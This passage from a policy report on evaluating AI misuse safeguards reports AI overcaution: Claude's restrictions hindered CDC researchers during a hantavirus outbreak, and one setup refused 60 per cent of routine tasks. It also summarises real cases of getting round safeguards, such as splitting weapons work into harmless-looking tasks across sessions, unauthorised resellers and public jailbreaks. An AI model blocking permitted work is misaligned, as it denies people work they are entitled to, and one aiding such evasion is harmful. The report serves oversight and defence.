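In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not intervene, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports.

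The classifiers let most of the toxin work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, and this was specialist research on new compounds. A test based only on the classifiers' written rules would have found nothing wrong. To determine whether these cases count as safeguard failures, testers have to decide whether to judge a classifier by its rules or by the harm it is supposed to prevent.

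Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic itself does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

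### Cyberattacks and conventional weapons

Anthropic has much stronger evidence of harm from cyberattacks. In November 2025 it described a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude to carry out largely autonomous attacks. Anthropic reported that by September 2026 criminals and lone individuals were working in the same way. One Russian espionage operation, which targeted more than 20 organisations, used AI to monitor whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. These cases show that attackers obtained useful help, but Anthropic doesn't always say whether a safeguard intervened.

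In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into harmless-looking tasks across several sessions. A group in northern Yemen used the same method to get help with guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

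Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that was a case of unauthorised copying. This is encouraging, but the cases include only misuse that Anthropic detected, and Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months by the end of the period covered.

### A question, a bypass and a capability

Press accounts often merge three claims: that someone asked a harmful question, that they bypassed a safeguard, and that the answer made them more able to cause harm. The evidence for each claim varies from case to case. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places the Journal's findings beside a statement that users can bypass refusal rules. A reader could easily conclude that the hundreds of users had all used jailbreaks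 and obtained working instructions.

| Case | Harmful or dual-use request | Safeguard bypassed | Capability gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | Yes, by hundreds of people | Unclear, since ChatGPT may simply have answered | Unknown |
| Boko Haram | Yes, according to former members | Yes, according to former members | Claimed but not measured |
| Bird flu researcher | Yes | Location rules, but not the stronger models' classifiers | Limited, by Anthropic's estimate |
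| Toxin researchers | Yes | Location rules; classifiers allowed most of the work | Unknown |
| Weapons group in Yemen | Yes | Yes, in part | Help with software, but the rocket test apparently failed |

Developers rely on the last distinction when they defend themselves. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that companies responded to earlier examples of dangerous answers by saying these did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. The mixed results of the uplift trials suggest that this may be true, but it does not mean the safeguards worked.

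### Why nobody can calculate a bypass rate from these cases

A bypass rate is the number of successful bypasses divided by the number of attempts, and a developer knows neither number. Suppose users made 100,000 attempts in a month and the developer detected 50 successful bypasses. If it detected half of the successes, there were 100 and the rate was 0.1 per cent, but if it detected one in a hundred, there were 5,000 and the rate was 5 per cent.

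The successful attacks that a developer misses also differ from those it finds. A request that evades a classifier does not trigger an alert from that classifier, so failed attempts are the easiest to detect and the best attacks are the hardest. Because bans depend on detection, a rise in bans could mean that misuse has increased or that detection has improved.

Companies rarely publish the total number of attempts, and attempts would be hard to count even with full access to company logs. A project split into fifty innocent-looking requests could count as one attempt or fifty. Someone who gives up on one chatbot and succeeds with another appears in the first company's records only as a failure. Anthropic's figure of nine refusals in ten does give a proportion, but it covers only the direct requests in a single case, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical.

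Serious misuse is rare, so reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations is an inefficient way for a developer to estimate what its classifiers miss. If one conversation in a million contained a successful bypass, reviewers would have to read about three million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sending known test requests through the live system takes far less work, and the developer knows exactly how many attempts there were.

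### When the safeguards stop the wrong people

The Journal also reported a case in which safeguards hindered legitimate work. According to Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. It is unclear from the published summaries how many requests Claude blocked or whether the delay affected the outbreak response. Even so, CDC staff are among the users biology safeguards should obstruct least, especially during an outbreak.

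OpenAI's executives have reportedly resisted making their models refuse many biology questions. A lenient policy helps public-health workers, but it may also have contributed to the answers that alarmed the Journal's experts.

Developers have mainly responded with vetted access, in which approved scientists face fewer automatic blocks. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run such programmes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested building on the protocols pharmaceutical companies use for dangerous material. Citing its toxin cases, Anthropic argues that vetting is the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities, because nobody can reliably tell from a technical question whether the asker means harm.

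This is a good argument against relying on classifiers alone, but vetting has weaknesses too. Several people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists backed by credible institutions, so a credential check might have let them in. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Vetting may also take too long for a health worker who first needs the model during an outbreak. A vetted-access programme therefore needs its own safeguard tests, including attempts to join under a false identity or to use an approved scientist's stolen login.

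### What field cases add to laboratory tests

Testers usually attack one model in one conversation, but real users often go around the safeguards. The chikungunya platform sent refused requests to another company, the bird flu researcher worked with weaker models, and the group in Yemen spread its project over many sessions. Testing whether one model refuses one request would miss all three cases.

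Juelich concludes that companies should test their systems against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, has built a simpler test, a benchmark of requests for help with preparing terrorist activity. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that almost a third of the models' responses in the pilot run gave meaningful help. Unlike in field cases, the number of attempts is known, but the benchmark rates only the responses and doesn't measure what anyone managed to do with them.

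A developer could also re-create a whole case by giving a red team several accounts and a project that takes weeks, then banning the accounts it detects. It could measure how much of the project the team completes and how soon the team regains access after each ban. Anthropic can compare the results with one real case, in which the operator of the chikungunya platform took only days to regain access.

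## What standards, laws and company policies require

Developers did most of the safeguard testing described so far voluntarily. The main exception is the European Union, where the law requires developers of the most powerful models to run adversarial tests on them and document the results. US state laws mostly require companies to publish a safety plan and follow it, while the federal government relies on guidance and agreements.

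The table compares the main public instruments. It separates safeguard testing from risk assessment, which can involve much less. A company could assess risk by measuring its model's knowledge and listing its filters without testing them.

| Instrument | Binding? | Safeguard testing? | Who tests? | When to repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft, January 2025) | No | Recommended | A capable red team, preferably independent | When safeguards change; periodically for misuse detection |
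| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Adversarial testing of the model | The developer | No interval in the article |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it offers a way to comply with the Act | Yes | The developer and outside evaluators | At chosen trigger points and after important changes; reports on top models every six months |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, but companies must publish their approach | The company decides | Yearly review of the plan; a report with each new model |
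| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | The company decides | Yearly review of the plan |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Independent audit | An outside auditor | Yearly from 2028 |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Mainly on federal agencies | Apparently no general duty | Government testers, by agreement | No known interval |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Internal controls and outside audit | The company and an auditor | No known interval |

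### Europe's duty to attack the model

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The duty began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later and can now demand information, access to a model or a recall, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

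The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules wrote that they had expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Companies can sign the Code or show compliance with the EU AI Act in another way, but signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories must manage four risks in every case, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a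 talk published by FAR.AI.

Measure 5.1, the main term on circumvention, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The drafters did not specify an attack success rate or a number of expert hours. Each company instead defines and justifies the level of risk it accepts, and adds a safety margin in case someone circumvents its safeguards. For example, a company that would tolerate a jailbreak that takes an expert 100 hours to find might require that its own testers fail to find one in 200 hours.

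Letting companies set their own standard could make the duty very weak. The Code limits this by making them defend the standard in a Model Report, which they send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to cover:

- the model's risks with safeguards in place, compared with the risks when testers draw out its full capabilities;
- each safeguard, how it meets the robustness requirement, and its limitations;
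- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold.

This is more than most system cards contain. The random samples are especially useful because they let a regulator check whether the grader's verdicts were reasonable. But the report goes to the AI Office, so outside researchers may never see the details they need to compare companies.

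### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Code's terms on outside evaluators address several of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints about jailbreak reporting. After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators with access to both versions can measure the jailbreak tax, which is the capability a model loses when it is jailbroken. A signatory doesn't have to provide this access if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed.

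Signatories may not use legal or technical means to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. They may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, which helps keep a private test set useful for the next round of testing. In return, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure policy and not deliberately endanger the public.

The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, whereas the confidentiality terms of the American biology bounties have no end date. The Code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. A company could plausibly apply that exception to many CBRN jailbreaks, so the limit may have less effect in this field than in others.

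### When Europe's rules call for another test

The Code sets different schedules for different kinds of checks. Companies run quick evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. For example, a company might rerun a fixed set of attacks every month and before opening the model to a new group of customers.

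A company carries out a full risk assessment before releasing a model. Measure 7.6 requires another if the company has reason to believe its case for release no longer holds. A newly published jailbreak could be such a reason. For a company's most capable models, the measure also calls for an updated Model Report at least every six months.

The six-month rule does not require a company to update the report if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, even if attack techniques have improved. If a new attack exposes a weakness in an unchanged model, the update would have to come from the condition on the case for release, which depends on the company noticing the weakness.

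Signatories also review their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. The European Commission cites safeguards becoming "materially less effective" as one such reason. The yearly review covers whether the company's processes are suitable and whether it followed them. It does not by itself require a new round of test attacks.

Enforcement will depend on whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to question what companies send it. The drafting experts recommended 100 people for its safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also wanted the Commission to review the safety chapter regularly, such as every two years.

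### NIST's unfinished guidance on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, gives much more detailed advice on testing safeguards than the single action in NIST's 2024 profile. The latest version is a second draft, which NIST published in January 2025 after more than 70 experts commented on the first. The last event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the close of the second consultation in March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

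One possible reason is that the draft implements President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Trump revoked the same month the draft came out.

NIST recommends judging a red team by whether it can achieve a goal set in advance, and comparing its expertise, resources and time with those of a realistic attacker. If the team has less than the attacker would, the developer should compensate, for example by giving the team extra access or splitting a hard task into pieces. The team should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker could find out.

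The same reasoning supports the grey-box access that government testers receive. Nobody knows how many weeks of ordinary access would give a tester the same advantage as inside information, so the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

NIST suggests that developers record each red team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time. OpenAI's system cards give only some of this information for the company's private red teams.

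AI 800-1 is less specific than the Code about how often to repeat tests. Under the draft, developers should consider another round of red-teaming if they add safeguards in response to a risk, and should "periodically" assess their systems for detecting misuse. They should also update their public reports regularly, for example with each major version of a model. NIST gives no number of months for any of these, so the draft does not clarify what "regularly" means in the 2024 profile either.

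A longer profile from the University of California, Berkeley, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), is also voluntary. It advises developers to check or update their main risk-management steps, including red-teaming, whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment, rather than on set dates. This works well before launch, when there are many such decisions, but a company that leaves a finished model on sale for a year may not face another one.

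### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside parties to check whether those safeguards work. Catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report with each new or substantially modified model.

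A company has to explain its approach to testing safeguards, but the law does not prescribe a test. If the company's framework promises only a light check before launch, a light check is enough to keep that promise. The law is still useful because a company that promises more can now face a penalty for failing to do it, whereas before it risked only embarrassment.

Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, but developers in New York have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. California's definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. A company that learns of a dangerous jailbreak before anyone has used it therefore probably does not have to report it there, although an early warning would be more valuable for safeguards than a later report of harm.

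Illinois goes further with SB 315, which provides for yearly independent audits from 2028. The audits will serve as annual safeguard evaluations if auditors try to circumvent the safeguards. But a company with a weak procedure could pass every year if auditors only check that it followed its own procedures.

Companies can probably satisfy several of these regimes with one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws mainly on the European Code and to a lesser extent on California's SB 53. A company that writes its framework to the European standard would promise more than California requires, and could then have to keep that promise there.

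### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government has tested many models, although no general law compels companies to submit them. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which it can test models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use weapons information unavailable to private red teams.

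Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, which suits capability evaluations, so the count of 40 may include evaluations that didn't test safeguards. CAISI has also tested safeguards, including for Anthropic.

Agreements are quick to make, but they depend on both sides wanting them to continue. Days after the announcement, the government took its press release offline. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the reason was sensitivities within the White House. The removal left companies and the public less certain about the policy, though it did not cancel the agreements.

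An executive order issued on 2 June 2026 set up an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Executive orders mainly instruct federal agencies. After the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic offered to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the testing, and notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, which suggests that the order did not already require them.

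Early access to the safeguards is the most useful part of the offer, because officials could then test them, as well as the model's capabilities, before the public release.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that the six companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these oversight measures necessarily involves trying to jailbreak a company's models.

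The federal position has changed only slightly since then. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it has issued, with two security agencies, ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents act without instruction, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### What the companies ask of themselves

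Some leading developers also have policies that link a model's capabilities to the protection it needs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared the policies of eight companies with the European Code. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

| Company | Framework | What counts as enough protection against CBRN misuse | When the company reports |
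|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | A reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable | Every three to six months, and at major launches |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before a High model's release | At major launches |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | A safety case that the risk is acceptable before public launch | At major launches |

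All three companies rely on judgement instead of a pass mark. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the evidence that safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leaders. The company requires safeguards for a model at its Critical level during development as well as at release. Google DeepMind prepares a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", such as being able to give significant help with a mass-casualty weapon. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

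A safety case can include evidence that a single number would leave out, such as how quickly the company bans accounts. But the company writes the argument and decides whether it is convincing. Two companies could have the same red-team result, such as a universal jailbreak found after seven hours of expert work, and reach opposite conclusions without either one breaking its policy.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The 2025 version required safeguards for models above its CBRN threshold to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic promised not to proceed without adequate protection. The 2026 version emphasizes Risk Reports more, which explain how Anthropic's safeguards relate to its models' capabilities and to likely attackers. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

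The Risk Reports are the closest the three policies come to a regular schedule. Anthropic must reconsider its safeguards for each report even if it hasn't launched anything, whereas a company that reports only at launches may say nothing new about an older model that millions of people still use. But the reports, which are due every few months, don't necessarily require new tests. None of the three companies appears to have publicly committed to attacking the safeguards of a model already on sale at fixed intervals.

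OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. This is open about commercial pressure, but it means that a careless competitor could lead OpenAI to weaken its own requirements.

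### GovAI's proposals for biology

A developer can currently satisfy its own policy without publishing results that outsiders could compare with another company's. In 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, tried to fix this for biological misuse. Its report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, makes seven recommendations organised around four principles. The report has not been formally peer reviewed.

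Two of the recommendations are meant to make companies' reports comparable. Companies would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and publish the results for each category of biological risk, along with the share of harmless prompts the safeguards block. They would also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they are bypassed.

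That last item would capture the jailbreak tax. A standard definition of a bypass would also prevent changes like the one OpenAI made to its count of findings between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. As with other benchmarks, the organisers would have to keep some prompts secret and replace them often.

GovAI also wants companies to assess each major deployment configuration separately. For example, a single assessment of the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be wrong for at least one of them. The same problem is less visible when a company sells a model through its own app and through several cloud platforms that don't all run the same filters.

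Company thresholds are broad, so a model that has just reached OpenAI's High level can face the same formal requirement as one close to the next level. GovAI therefore recommends that companies specify how requirements tighten as biological uplift increases within a level. It also recommends that they report how they reassess and update their safeguards when new findings emerge.

This fits the evidence on uplift, which suggests that models' ability to help novices rises gradually rather than jumping at one threshold. But it would be hard to put into practice, because the laboratory trials are too small and slow to tell whether uplift has risen by a third between two models released four months apart. Companies would probably have to rely on question sets, despite their limits.

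The remaining two recommendations protect legitimate science. As models become more useful to biologists, companies would offer vetted researchers trusted access and add other oversight to make up for the relaxed restrictions. For instance, a vetted virologist might face fewer blocks but closer review of how they use the model.

GovAI acknowledges that these steps would not show whether a deployment's overall protection is adequate, because current evaluations mostly cover the model rather than access controls and monitoring after release. It therefore outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine results from every layer and indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. Customers and regulators could understand a level much more easily than a 200-page system card.

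A combined score can hide the weakest layer. A deployment with excellent monitoring and a poor identity check might get a respectable average score, but an attacker would use a false identity. Evaluators could avoid this by attacking the complete system and basing the level on the easiest route they find.

### Whether shared rules should be mandatory

The case for mandatory rules starts from competition. Strong safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a company that builds them may lose business to one that doesn't. A careful company also can't protect the public alone, because attackers can use whichever capable model is easiest to break. OpenAI's clause about competitors and Anthropic's change of policy both suggest that voluntary commitments weaken under competitive pressure, even at companies that take the danger seriously.

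Anthropic makes a version of this argument. After the Fable 5 affair, it proposed a shared, voluntary standard and said the rules should eventually become "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. The company had an obvious interest in equal treatment, because the export controls had applied only to its models. But the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, since a known procedure for judging jailbreaks would have been fairer to the company and more useful to the government.

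Many experts favour independent testing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed specialists on possible safety measures. Between 62 and 87 per cent, depending on the area of risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would effectively reduce risk, and 98 per cent thought such audits technically feasible. The paper concludes that regulation should mandate independent oversight, among other things. The survey did not measure whether audits actually reduce risk. Government red teams have since found jailbreaks that developers missed, which is better evidence for independent oversight.

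Supporters of voluntary rules mostly argue that the science is too young for mandatory ones. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, welcomed the first draft of AI 800-1 in 2024 as a step towards "voluntary best practices". They said that attackers are difficult to profile and that methods for evaluating safeguards are immature. NIST agreed about the methods, and warned in its second draft that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions.

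This is a serious objection to a fixed legal test. If a legislature had required companies to pass the best public benchmark of 2024, companies would now be working to block attacks that no longer matter, and passing it would give false assurance. Victoria Pillitteri of NIST told Washington Technology that even the institute's standards cannot keep pace with AI, and a statute is usually much harder to revise than a standard.

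Another advantage of company-specific rules is that tests can suit the product. An open-weight model and a hosted chat app need different tests, and a uniform test could easily measure the wrong thing for one of them. Companies that write their own policies can also experiment, and others can copy what works. For example, Anthropic published the design of its classifiers, and FAR.AI now recommends similar defences to everyone.

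But these objections apply much more to prescribing how companies test than to requiring them to test at all. The EU separates the two. The Act makes adversarial testing compulsory, while the Code leaves companies to choose their attacks, justify their standard and use better methods as they appear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may shape expectations well beyond Europe. The AI Frontiers commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) also predicts that the Code will push companies towards safer practices, but it appeared the same week as the Code, before anyone could see the effects.

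The most defensible rule at present would require every developer of a highly capable model to let qualified outsiders attack each of its major deployment configurations, and to report the attackers' access, time and results in a common format. The testers would choose the attacks. The rule would be useful even without a pass mark, because regulators and customers could see which safeguards failed quickly. Unlike voluntary frameworks, it would also cover companies that have no policy of their own.

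## How often to repeat the tests

NIST asks organisations to test "regularly", and most laws and company policies set dates for reports and reviews but not for new test attacks on a system. Organisations must therefore choose an interval themselves. The choice depends on how quickly test results stop applying to the system in use, and on how much harm a new bypass could do before anyone notices it.

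### Why results go out of date

Some test results are out of date by the time they are published. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, covertly tested the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that were available in spring 2026. All four refused at first. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, the investigators then used familiar jailbreak techniques and got a plan for a bombing or an attack on the power grid from each chatbot in under 12 hours. By the time the GAO published its findings on 18 November, all four companies were selling newer models. The GAO also withheld which chatbot produced which plan, so customers cannot check whether a particular company has fixed the problem.

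A new model is the most obvious reason to test again, but safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Grok 4.6 on routine research tasks and on harmful ones disguised as ordinary research. The version on sale when LatchBio published its analysis did significantly better than the versions it had tested earlier under the same name. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the newer version refused 59.2 per cent of the harmful tasks and completed 64.8 per cent of the routine ones. Customers would have had just as little warning if the safeguards had got worse.

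Many safeguards sit outside the model, so a developer can change them without retraining it. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes one set-up with GPT-5.5 in which 60 per cent of routine tasks ended in a refusal. A filter on the API caused two-thirds of those refusals before the model could respond. *RefusalBench*, a comparison of 19 models in May 2026, attributes the differences between companies mainly to the route by which a request reaches the model. Testers should therefore record the date and the access route as well as the model's name.

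A system that has not changed can become easier to break when somebody publishes a new attack. AISI needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model because a working attack was already public. An accurate test from the week before that attack was published could have been misleading a week later.

Old test results also become less useful as models become more capable. Even if the safeguards are as strong as before, bypassing them now gives an attacker better help, so protection that was adequate for the old model may be inadequate for the new one. Severity ratings also become outdated. Tom's Hardware notes that a zero on the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale may not mean the same thing in 2028 as in 2026.

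Finally, a developer may offer the same model in a new configuration. If the developer adds web browsing or sells the model through another cloud platform, the earlier test result does not cover the new tool or the other platform's filters.

### What changed between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

A new version of a model can be better protected in one domain and worse in others. Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

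A company that retested only biology would have concluded that the upgrade was safer, and one that looked only at the total from random search would have concluded that it was less safe. When the model changes, testers need to rerun the attacks in every domain and report each result separately.

The fall from ten jailbreaks to zero is less significant than it looks. The ten may have shared one idea, in which case a single repair could have stopped them all. Some may also have dropped from just above FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold to just below it. The graders also missed a third of real successes in biology.

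FAR.AI also tested the two models two weeks apart, and Grok's developer could have changed its filters in between. FAR.AI allowed Grok 4.5 longer answers (up to 30,000 tokens, compared with 8,192 for the older model), which could make the newer model look slightly worse but can't explain the improvement in biology.

F5's security index also supports the view that Grok 4.5 was weaker overall. Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3 (higher is better), although it was the most capable model the company had entered. F5 uses its own attacks, so the agreement is useful but doesn't confirm FAR.AI's result for any particular domain.

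### Testing by the calendar and testing after events

An organisation can test its safeguards on fixed dates or whenever something relevant happens. Testing after an event finds gaps sooner, provided the organisation knows about the event. If a new filter opens a gap, a test on the day of the change may find it, while annual testing could leave it open for most of a year.

But the people responsible for testing don't find out about some events. A customer may not know that a supplier has changed a filter, and a developer may not know that criminals are sharing a new jailbreak. Scheduled tests limit how long such problems can go unexamined. They also prevent a company from skipping every test because it judges each change too small to justify one.

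Three kinds of test are useful here:

- A **regression suite** is a fixed set of attacks and harmless requests that a program can rerun in hours. It shows whether something that used to work has stopped working.
- An **expert red team** takes weeks and can find new kinds of attack.
- A **continuous bounty** can bring in reports at any time, but the developer can't control when outsiders look or what they try.

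| Event | First test | Further testing |
|---|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned model | Regression suite in every domain, before release | Expert red team if the model is more capable or its safeguards work differently |
| Changed filter or refusal rule | Regression suite, with extra harmless requests | Variations on the attacks the change was meant to stop |
| Newly reported or published jailbreak | Reproduce it on every configuration | Expert red team if the technique is new |
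| Model reaches a higher capability threshold | Expert red team, before release | Larger bounty rewards |
| New tool, customer group or cloud platform | Regression suite on that configuration | Red-teaming aimed at the new feature |
| Signs of misuse in real accounts | Re-create the case with new wording | Test of account bans and identity checks |
| No known change | Scheduled regression suite and continuous bounty | Scheduled expert red team |

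The regression suite is usually the first test because it costs little to run, but it is the easiest to overrate. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. A suite should therefore include some scripted conversations, though even then it can't replace people who invent new attacks.

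### A simple model of the interval

A small calculation shows how the interval and the quality of a test work together. It is an illustration, and its inputs are invented.

Suppose an organisation tests every *T* months, and each test has a probability *d* of finding a particular bypass. The bypass appears at a random moment between two tests, so the average wait until the next test is *T*/2. On average, 1/*d* tests are needed to find it. The first comes after *T*/2 months, and each of the remaining 1/*d* − 1 tests adds another *T* months:

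mean time to discovery = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

| Interval between tests | Each test finds a quarter of bypasses (*d* = 0.25) | Each test finds half (*d* = 0.5) | Each test finds all (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 42 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 10.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 month | 3.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months |

On this measure, a quarterly test that finds every bypass is as good as a monthly test that finds half of them. An organisation can therefore improve its protection by finding more of the bypasses in each test, as well as by testing more often. For example, a monthly suite that catches one new bypass in ten would take 9.5 months on average to find a new bypass, while a red team that tests twice a year and catches eight in ten would take 4.5 months.

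Testing more often also brings diminishing returns. With *d* = 0.5, moving from annual to quarterly tests adds three tests a year and saves 13.5 months. Moving from quarterly to monthly adds eight tests and saves only three more months.

The bypass stays open until the developer fixes it, so the total time it is open includes the repair as well as the search. If repairs take a month, the total with *d* = 0.5 is 19 months for annual tests, 5.5 for quarterly tests and 2.5 for monthly ones. Anthropic took less than three weeks to bring Fable 5 back with a new classifier in June 2026, but it had taken the model offline and was under unusual pressure. With monthly tests, a slow repair can easily take longer than the search, so the developer may gain more by speeding up repairs than by testing every week.

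The same reasoning supports testing after events such as updates. If an update creates the bypass and the organisation tests immediately, the initial wait of *T*/2 disappears. The mean falls to *T*(1/*d* − 1), which for quarterly tests with *d* = 0.5 is 3 months instead of 4.5.

Averages hide the slow cases. With *d* = 0.5, one bypass in 16 would survive four quarterly tests and remain undiscovered after a year.

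### Where the model fails

The model assumes that each test is an independent chance to find the bypass. This isn't true of a fixed suite, which repeats the same attacks. Suppose a suite always catches half of all bypasses and never catches the other half. The average value of *d* is still 0.5, but the suite would miss the second half even if it ran every day. The organisation has to change the attacks, the testers or both to find those bypasses, so the schedule should specify how much of each test will be new.

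The model also leaves out people outside the organisation, who may report the bypass first. Suppose they would do so after *m* months on average if nobody else were looking, with an equal chance of a report in every month. Writing *q* for e^(−*T*/*m*), the mean time until either the tests or the outsiders find it is:

*m* × [1 − *dm*(1 − *q*) / (*T*(1 − (1 − *d*)*q*))]

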